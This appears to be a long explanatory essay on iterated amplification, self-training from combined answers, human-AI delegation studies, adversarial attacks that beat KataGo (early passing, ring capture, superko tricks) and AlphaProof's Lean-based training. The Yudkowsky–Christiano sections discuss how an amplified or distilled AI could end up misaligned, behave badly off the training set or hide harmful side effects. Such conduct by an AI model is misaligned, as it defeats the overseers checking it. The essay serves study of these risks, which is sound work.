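Suppose a question about a long contract splits into 100 sub-questions, one per clause, and copies of A answer each one correctly 99% of the time. If their errors are independent and the final answer is right only when all 100 sub-answers are, it will be right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A would then train on that answer.

The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Self-Improvement* that when any wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, the combined error rate is at least that of the worst part and at most the sum of the parts' error rates. For the contract, the error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the mistakes always fall on the same contracts, to 100%, if no two ever fall on the same one.

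Even an answer that is right 37% of the time may be worth having. If ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong, and ξ is the chance that the method of combining fails even when the parts are correct, then combined answers are more accurate than A's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is smaller than A's direct error. If A gets only 10% of whole contracts right by itself, its error is 90%, so combined answers with an error of 63% are a clear improvement. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that collaboration between copies doesn't have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all.

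Better training answers don't guarantee a better model, though. Shin and colleagues' proof guarantees improvement only when twice the sum ε + ξ, plus allowances for limited data and imperfect training, is below the model's current error. For the contract, twice the sum is 126%, and an error can't exceed 100%, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

A loop like this can fail abruptly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on their own answers to increasingly hard problems, including addition of longer and longer numbers. Accuracy held up despite some mistakes in the training data, but past a certain point each round's errors corrupted the next round's data until accuracy crashed, which the paper calls an error avalanche.

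Repetition is a partial remedy. If the person puts each sub-question to three copies of A and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong reading falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 100 readings come out right 97% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to get a language model through a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. It credits the result to errors that were sufficiently uncorrelated, though a few steps still took more rounds of voting than the rest. Copies of one model are less likely to err independently when the question is vague. If A misunderstands a legal term, all three copies probably will, and the majority answer will be wrong.

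### Combined answers as training data

Shin and colleagues also ran the loop, citing iterated amplification as a precedent. Their models answered the parts of a problem, combined them by a supplied method, and trained on the combined answers without seeing correct answers to the whole problem. For comparison, they trained models on the direct answers those models gave to the same problems.

In one task, the model had to find a route through a chain of linked rooms. A model that solved single rooms 99.4% of the time averaged 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds of training. One that solved single rooms 79.9% of the time averaged only 19.4% on the chains. These results help quantify Gurkenglas's point about grounding. Correct answers at the lowest level can support the levels above, but they have to be very reliable.

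Combining partial results can also introduce errors. To add 1160 and 2245, the model added 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, and a program joined the results into 33105. The right answer is 3405, because the second block produces a carry. Without a filter, accuracy rose at first and then fell. When the team discarded every problem with a carry between blocks, progress resumed, and the model could solve even the kind of sums the filter had removed.

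Filtering did not help on a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining 01111 to 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the program picks the longer of the two separate runs and returns four. With such cases filtered out, correct training answers never included a run that extended across the join, which is the kind of gap that more rounds of training can't fix. Accuracy on runs across the join fell towards zero once they were three symbols longer than any run in the separate pieces.

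Language models improved more when they learned from answers combined from simpler steps than from their own direct answers, which brought little progress. Asked when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, for example, a model first named King George III and then gave the year, 1820. In the first round, combined answers were right 45% of the time for the smallest model and 65% for the largest, and the smallest model gained least. On command-line programs, a model trained on combinations of two to four commands averaged 88% on test programs of up to six commands. The average dropped to 46% when the test programs used only commands the model had practised on their own.

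Shin and colleagues also found that the loop can prepare a model to learn from a rule-based verifier. In a task that required five operations on a string, ordinary reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer by chance, so the verifier never gave a reward. After a short warm-up on combined answers, only 77% of them correct, the model was right often enough to earn rewards, and it then improved steadily. The verifier provided the external check that iterated amplification lacks.

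In all these experiments, the researchers or their datasets specified how to split each problem. Christiano hoped people would find good splits.

### Splitting tasks with real people

In most tests with people, the model splits the task, which reverses the roles Christiano proposed. In iterative subtask delegation, a model divides a task, answers the parts it is confident about, and leaves the rest to a person. It then combines the answers for the person to review. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with unaided judgment on 3,957 safety-related items, such as spotting dangerous plans or deceptive answers. The study also tested another form of help, and collected judgments from 416 people in total.

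Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of items unaided and 64.5% with delegation. Gemini, the model behind the delegation, was right on about 63.4% by itself. This technically meets Christiano and colleagues' standard, which only requires the person and the model together to beat the model alone. But the gain came from items that Gemini got right, where the raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points. On items that it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

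If a model trained on such answers, it would see fewer corrections of its own mistakes than if the people had worked alone, and corrections are what the human is there for. One likely reason is that the people had little left to do. On one of the eight datasets, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance. (The comparison between conditions was observational, and on two of the datasets the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting, so the small overall difference deserves less weight than the pattern beneath it.)

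An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a more basic failure. Under delegation, every answer on deception-detection tasks was wrong, in all three datasets that included them. The model had split the task into questions about what the conversation was about and dropped the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For logic puzzles, it translated each statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle. The paper proposes matching the splitting instructions to the type of task, which may well fix these particular cases.

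### Parts that cannot see the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised a deeper version of this problem in 2018. He pictured a huge bureaucracy of people who each work for a day, pass on notes, and never see the overall plan. The bureaucracy as a whole may not be decent even if everyone in it is. For example, people could carry out the steps of a computer program by hand without understanding its purpose, and their good intentions would not affect its results.

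He asked how people who could learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, would together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it only by following steps they didn't understand, none of them could tell whether the design was for good or ill. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer in general, 

because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. His plan is to build weak agents that don't do this optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He said he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned, and agreed that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search, in which case the scheme fails. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can break intellectual work into pieces, and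 wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also disputed the comparison with AlphaGo. He argued that the Go program stays on course because its search ends with an exact definition of winning. He contrasted it with a network that chooses somewhat better Go moves when it runs for longer. Training a second network to produce those later moves directly would work only as far as the moves kept improving, and no outside measure would show when they had stopped. Christiano granted that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time, but he did not consider this a strong objection because he expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

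### Capability and alignment in Go

Go programs have a single measure of success, which makes it hard to see how one could be capable but misaligned. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (Mennen, 2018) separates the two. A program that optimizes for winning but loses to moderate players is aligned and weak. A strong but misaligned program could be built by combining tree search with a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. It would become very good at steering games towards the positions the network rates highly, whether or not they lead to a win.

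AlphaGo Zero could go wrong like this on a small scale whenever it overrates a bad position, because the search then looks for ways to reach it. But as the search looks further ahead, it finds that the positions that follow are worse than predicted, and the program corrects the value. Mennen therefore argues that search improves both capability and alignment, while distillation loses some of each because it copies imperfectly. On this view, iterated amplification needs each round of amplification to be able to repair any alignment problems caused by the previous distillation.

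The repairs ultimately depend on finished games in Go but on the person in iterated amplification, and the results from Shi and colleagues suggest that people may correct less when a model does more of the work. A rise in test scores does not show that the repairs are happening. Deep Cogito, a company that releases open language models, announced in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that it trains them by iterated distillation and amplification, which it calls an alignment strategy. The main result it highlights is about capability: its models outperform others of the same size on standard benchmarks.

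Christiano warned against copying AlphaGo Zero too closely, saying in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter, Ofer, explained that tree search maximises whatever function it is given, and maximising an imperfect statement of what people want hard enough leads away from what they want. This problem doesn't arise in Go because the function is exactly right. Christiano instead puts his hope in amplification by longer thinking, which might make a policy both smarter and more aligned if it starts out close enough to being aligned.

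### Is the copying step safe?

Ofer considered distillation the hardest part of the scheme. Even if the person and the copies of A together give excellent answers, training rewards a new A only for matching them on the training questions. Many different networks could do that, including some that would behave badly on questions outside the training set. A flawed copy of a trusted adviser might do harm, whereas a weak copy of a Go player only loses more games.

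An exact copy would avoid this. Yudkowsky found the idea appealing, since a perfect imitation of a person would have that person's intentions and nothing extra. But exact imitation is hard. It is easier to write a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI system able to imitate people that well would probably already be dangerous, and a looser imitation would not guarantee that nothing extra is there. Yudkowsky's example of the risk is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as requested but also sends out mobile phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else.

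Christiano agreed that no one can rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that the amplified system, which is smarter than the A it is training, could inspect A's internal workings and recognise harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding or ruling out the situations in which A would behave worst. He called both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either were proved impossible.

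Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed Ofer to the same methods, which include training on deliberately difficult cases. Ofer replied that developers who accept such restrictions would compete with developers who don't, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned system this way within ten times as long as an unrestricted one would take. Ofer still thought that amplification might be the most promising approach available, but expected it to need help from governance. In the same thread, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that things would be fine without any coordination.

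## KataGo: superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. It learns through the same loop of search and imitation as AlphaGo Zero, with additions that let it train with much less computation. For example, its network also learns to predict which player will end up owning each point on the board, so it learns from the details of the final position as well as from who won. Anyone can download the program and each released version of its network.

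In ordinary games, KataGo is stronger than any human player. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match, winning the last two games with a two-stone head start. Before the match, people in the Go world would have counted a single win for Shin as a success, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

Much weaker players can beat KataGo if they know where to attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to a novice.

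### Training an opponent for one program

In self-play, both sides improve together, but Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.

The adversary uses AlphaGo Zero's tree search with one change. The original search models the opponent as a copy of the player, which is accurate in self-play but not against KataGo. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's own network gives. The team could query that network on any position but did not use its weights.

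A randomly initialized network would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn very little, so the adversary began against an early version of KataGo and moved on to later versions as its win rate passed a threshold. It then trained against KataGo with more and more search.

Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to ordinary humans, even though KataGo beats strong humans. An Elo scale cannot represent this circle, because it gives each player a single strength. An adversary that beat KataGo after a long enough training run might just be a better Go player, in which case we would learn nothing about KataGo's weaknesses.

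### Passing too early

Training the first adversary took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search.

The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones through the areas that KataGo controls. Human players would call those stones dead because they can't be saved. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The scoring program then applies a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which AlphaGo Zero also used in self-play. KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains the adversary's stones, unless it has already made that area completely secure, so the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

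In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move in these games, its network estimated a better than 99.5% chance of winning and a lead of about 135 points. One pass later, KataGo had lost by an average of 86 points.

Under human rules, the players would agree to remove the dead stones and KataGo would win easily, so its loss could be seen as a technicality. Some people suggested that KataGo passes early because its developers set it up to play politely against humans. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features for polite play, that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others.

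The reply shows that the losses are real failures under KataGo's own rules. But the objection is partly right, because this attack reveals little about how well KataGo plays Go. The adversary also could no longer win once KataGo used even a short search of 32 simulations per move. With a simple patch that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

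### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary learned a very different attack, which doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. These points are the group's liberties. The attack has three stages:

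1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole group, which decides the game.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

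Wu hypothesizes that the network adds up liberties by passing information along a group's stones. On a ring, the information returns to its starting point, and the network counts the same liberties again. Wang and colleagues found that changing the color of a single stone, which broke the ring but barely affected the real state of the game, drastically changed the evaluations produced by many versions of KataGo. This shows that the ring shape causes the error, but not that double counting is the reason.

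| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched program and the last two for the original. Against the original, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary used only 600 simulations per move, and giving it more did not help.

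### Amateurs, other programs and a human attacker

A novice on the team beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were facing KataGo. This may have weakened it a little, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much.

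The attack also worked, though much less often, against programs the adversary had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman at the settings used. Even a few wins by a novice-level player are significant, because the best humans almost never beat such programs.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent. By comparison, Shin received two stones in a more ordinary game against a different version of KataGo. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations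 per move, and other people have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

KataGo had been public for about three years, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before, so its long record of strong play gave very little warning of them.

### How much does more search help?

With unlimited search, a program would follow every line of play to the end and never make a mistake. To test how much a realistic amount of search helps, Pelrine took the last position that KataGo could still have won from in each of ten games it lost. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 simulations, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

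But the adversary had adapted to opponents that search more. KataGo's decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of the adversary's wins against weaker search, and about 8.4 moves before it in wins against 10 million simulations. A search evaluates most new positions with the same network that misjudges rings, so it may not detect the danger until it reaches the capture, and every extra move makes the capture harder to reach. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion simulations in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

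Search makes the attack succeed less often and require more compute, but no practical amount of search prevents it. Ten million simulations already take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began using ring positions he had selected by hand to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary began winning again.

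Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. The second was to train KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

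| Defended program | Attack by a new adversary | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
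| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Longer searches partly protected the December 2023 network. When it used 65,536 simulations, the adversary that had won 65% of games won 27%, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another adversary beat the May 2024 network by building a bigger, oblong ring.

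The gift attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the research by FAR.AI, describes how KataGo plays a stone that needlessly lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but superko forbids it. The adversary takes the key point and saves a group that had been dead. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but this is evidently not enough if training rarely includes positions where the rule changes the outcome.

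After each of the nine rounds of training, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it used at least 16 simulations per move. The separately trained adversary still found a different kind of ring using less than 5% of the defended program's computation, though it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. To people, the rings would look only subtly different and be about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned the particular examples better than the general idea of a ring.

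Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging groups that breaks down on large ones. To test whether convolution was to blame, Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer from scratch on its own self-play games. It won two of three games against professionals, but at 512 simulations it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played it. This is strong evidence that convolution alone does not cause the weakness. They name self-play as a likely remaining cause, but they didn't train a comparable program by another method, so a general limitation of neural networks remains possible.

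### A correct score for too few situations

The program that scored KataGo's training games applied the rules correctly to every finished game, so KataGo's weakness on rings did not come from a checker accepting wrong answers. But the program could only score games that were played, and rings of this kind are rare in ordinary play.

Rare positions have very little influence on training. Under AlphaGo Zero's loss, the squared error of a value estimate can't exceed 4, since both the estimate and the result lie between −1 and 1. Suppose one training position in a million contains a dangerous ring. Even if the network gets all of them completely wrong, their value errors add at most 0.000004 to the average loss. But an opponent who can produce a ring in almost every game would beat that network almost every time.

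The score can mislead even when a ring does appear, because the winner of a game may not be the player who would have won with best play. In self-play, the opponent shares the same misjudgment, so it may never try to capture the ring. The ring's owner then wins, and the network trains on a correct result that reinforces its mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looked for such cases in two small games for which the researchers could compute perfect play. It counted positions that the player to move won in self-play but would have lost against perfect play. Standard AlphaZero failed sharply in one test, and succeeded once the researchers added a training signal based on the mathematical pattern behind perfect play. This fix requires knowing the pattern in advance, and nobody knows one for Go.

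There are theoretical reasons to expect better from self-play. Idealised versions provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Other researchers have argued that circles of the kind found here become rarer in real games as players improve. KataGo shows that neither argument guarantees much for a real training run, even a very long one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says AlphaGo Zero covers more of the possible positions by playing a very large number of games. However, more games between similar players can keep missing the same positions.

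Researchers have proposed several ways to widen the range of positions that self-play covers. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, which starts some self-play games from positions saved from earlier games or searches instead of from the empty board. This gives the program more practice with unusual positions, but only those that its own play or search has already reached. *Search-contempt* (2025) changes the search so that it steers towards positions the network misjudges. In a chess example, it reached a position the network wrongly rated as good for White, while ordinary search avoided that position, so the network had no chance to correct the error. The paper's main aim is cheaper training. An error that the search also misses would still be hard to find this way.

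People can add missing positions to the training data if they know which ones are missing. KataGo's training included hand-made positions from a complicated opening called the flying dagger, a known weakness of earlier programs. The vision transformer was trained without them, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it seemed to show the same weakness against the professional Ryan Li.

The program needs opponents that search for its unknown weaknesses. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would take more computation. Computation was already the main obstacle in the nine-round experiment, where finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

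## AlphaProof: a proof checker in place of game rules

Mathematical proof has rules as exact as those of Go. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to prove theorems with a version of AlphaZero's training loop in which the proof checker Lean replaces the rules of a game. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The biggest change from AlphaGo Zero is that a prover has no opponent, so the team had to find millions of problems for it to practise on.

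### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a short example:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states that for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The other lines are the proof, and each is a tactic, a small program that changes what the user still has to prove.

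| Tactic | Known fact | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| intro h | h: p ∧ q | q ∧ p |
| apply And.intro | h: p ∧ q | q, and separately p |
| exact h.right | h: p ∧ q | p |
| exact h.left | h: p ∧ q | none |

As the tactics run, they build a proof term, which encodes the whole argument. Here the term is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, then checks that the term really proves the statement. A tactic can be badly written without doing harm, because the kernel rejects any faulty term it builds. This suits a neural network well, since nobody has to trust its suggestions. (The kernel can have bugs of its own, and the release notes for Lean (2026) record a fix for one in July.)

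Proofs can also use earlier results, such as those in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors (Thomas Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

### A game without an opponent

Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, describes theorem proving in it as an interactive game with a "game board". The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals are left.

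OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), which describes an earlier Lean prover, identified two ways in which this game is harder than Go. One is the number of possible moves, which is at most 362 in Go but infinite in Lean, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. To prove that a number with a certain property exists, for example, the prover may have to come up with that number. OpenAI dealt with this by having a language model write the tactics.

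The other difficulty is that a prover has no opponent to keep the challenge at its level. If it faces a statement far beyond its ability, it just fails and gets no easier one. OpenAI addressed this by collecting statements of varying difficulty, without proofs, and retraining the model on each new batch of proofs it found. After eight rounds, the prover solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, compared with the previous best of 29.3%. AlphaProof used the same method on a much larger scale.

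### The network, the reward and the search

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the current position as text and returns several suggested tactics and a value, which estimates how many steps the proof still needs.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which started from random weights, AlphaProof's first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of publicly available code and mathematics, excluding Lean code. The team then taught it to use Lean from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib proofs, each pairing a position with the tactic a person had chosen there.

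The reward is −1 for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts toward the total. The total from the start of the example above is −3 rather than −4, because the last two tactics are in separate branches of one step each. Two branches of ten steps count as ten, while branches of 19 steps and one step count as 19. Hubert and colleagues note that this encourages the system to divide a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

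The tree search chooses moves by adding an estimated value to an exploration bonus, as AlphaGo Zero's does. The value here is higher for shorter proofs. A move that leads to a 20-step proof scores about 0.83, and one that leads to a 50-step proof scores about 0.61. Since the search cannot list every possible tactic, it samples six from the network at each new position and discards any that Lean rejects. It samples more at positions it visits often.

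If a tactic creates several goals, all of them need proofs, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest. The search can also return to any earlier position, whereas a move in Go is final once the opponent replies. AlphaProof therefore keeps a single search tree until it finds a proof or reaches its compute limit.

### A million problems in 80 million versions

People have published many mathematical problems in ordinary language, but few in Lean. The team therefore trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then attempted problems that already had a correct Lean version, and the team added its successful attempts to the training examples, which eventually numbered about 70,000. The model turned roughly a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, producing multiple versions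 of each problem.

A program called the matchmaker chose which statement AlphaProof would attempt next and randomly assigned it to prove or disprove that statement. The matchmaker's settings, which Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, partly served the purpose of an evenly matched opponent by giving less priority to statements that were too easy or too hard for the system. Statements that were new or that the system solved only some of the time got full priority. If the system kept failing after at least eight attempts, the priority fell to a tenth. After twelve successful proofs in a row, it fell to a thousandth, and a statement that the system had disproved was never chosen again. The search allowance began at 250 simulations and grew by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

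The network learned from completed proofs and disproofs, and the team discarded failed attempts. About 90% of each training batch came from AlphaProof's own results and 10% from Mathlib. As training went on, the network needed much less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach 30% even with far more search.

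This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

### When Lean checks the wrong theorem

Lean cannot detect a mistranslated problem, because it only checks the proof against the statement it is given. Before the 2024 IMO, the team tested its translator on 50 past IMO problems, with a single attempt at each. Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct. The translator did best in algebra, at 81.3%, and worst in combinatorics, at 33.3%.

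Such mistakes are easy to make. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Mistranslations do little harm in training. The false version of Fermat's theorem is still a valid exercise because AlphaProof can disprove it, after which the matchmaker drops it. Statements that become too easy soon lose nearly all their priority. Hubert and colleagues add that some wrong translations turned out to be interesting problems. The main drawback is wasted computing, along with some loss of control over what the system practises.

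To check translations automatically while improving the translator, the team also had a version of AlphaProof with limited computing power try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to an expert's. This test can accept a wrong translation because any two true statements are logically equivalent. A translation into an unrelated theorem would pass if AlphaProof could prove both that theorem and the expert's statement. The limit on computing power should confine such errors mostly to easy problems.

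A mistranslation matters much more when people want to prove the statement, or when it counts towards a test score. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, which experts had written by hand, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof. At the IMO, they had people do the official translations.

### Training on a single hard problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can keep learning with that one problem as its target, a process called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, guided by 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant. Another program makes small changes to the target's assumptions or conclusion. Promising variants become starting points for new ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of Lean statements for one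 problem. A copy of AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on these statements until it proves the target.

If the target is a claim about all positive whole numbers, the variants might include the same claim for even numbers only, or a weaker inequality that could serve as a step in the proof. Some variants will be false or pointless, but Lean can still check a proof or disproof of them, as in the main training.

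| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The IMO set excludes geometry, and the Putnam is a contest for undergraduates. Increasing the search 360-fold raised the success rates by about 11 points. Training on problem variants added about 15 more, but the largest runs used a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search. AlphaProof remained weakest in combinatorics, where it solved 20.3% of the IMO problems even at the largest budget, compared with 72.6% in algebra.

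This is the closest AlphaProof comes to setting its own tasks. Gemini is the proposer, AlphaProof the solver and Lean the verifier. Gemini gets no reward for useful variants and does not improve at writing them, whereas later systems also train the model that invents the Lean problems. AlphaProof needs no method for deciding which problems are worth setting, because every variant stays close to a problem that a person chose.

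### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 the team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. One of the two combinatorics problems was so hard to state in Lean that their first attempts failed after a whole day of work. Mathlib lacked much of the geometry the remaining problem needed, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled it.

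Several problems required an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth. The right answer was among the 500 every time.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two to three days of training on variants. Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours, so AlphaProof had much more time than they did. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The mathematicians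 Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four proofs under the contest's rules and gave them all full marks. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold, and only five solved the sixth problem, which AlphaProof also solved.

Translating the problems by machine instead of by hand would not necessarily have lowered the score. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly stated the same three problems that AlphaProof solved, but experts would still have had to pick out the correct translations. The judges had advised the team that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. Hubert and colleagues add that human contestants may also receive the problems in translation.

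### AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero, part by part

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An empty board | One of about 80 million statements |
| Move | One of up to 362 | Any Lean tactic |
| Source of difficulty | An equally strong opponent | The matchmaker's choice of problem |
| End | Two passes or a move limit | A proof, a disproof or a timeout |
| Reward | Win or loss | −1 per tactic |
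| Policy learns from | The search's visit shares | The tactics in completed proofs |
| Value predicts | The winner | The steps left in the longest branch |

Having no opponent gives AlphaProof one advantage. A win in self-play can come from a blind spot that both players share, such as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones, but a completed proof doesn't depend on an opponent's mistake.

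Every finished game of Go has a winner, but an attempted proof may run out of time and leave the statement undecided. AlphaProof learns nothing from those attempts, even though they involve the problems it most needs to improve on. It also cannot work on a kind of mathematics missing from its problem collection, unless training on variants happens to supply it.

People contributed far more to AlphaProof than to AlphaGo Zero. They wrote the text for its early training, the library of theorems it draws on, the million original problems and the first translations. The team also added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics to Lean. The system itself found most of the proofs it learned from. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, and that research also requires inventing new ones. They leave open how a system could learn which mathematics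 is interesting.

### Machine-checked proof in late 2026

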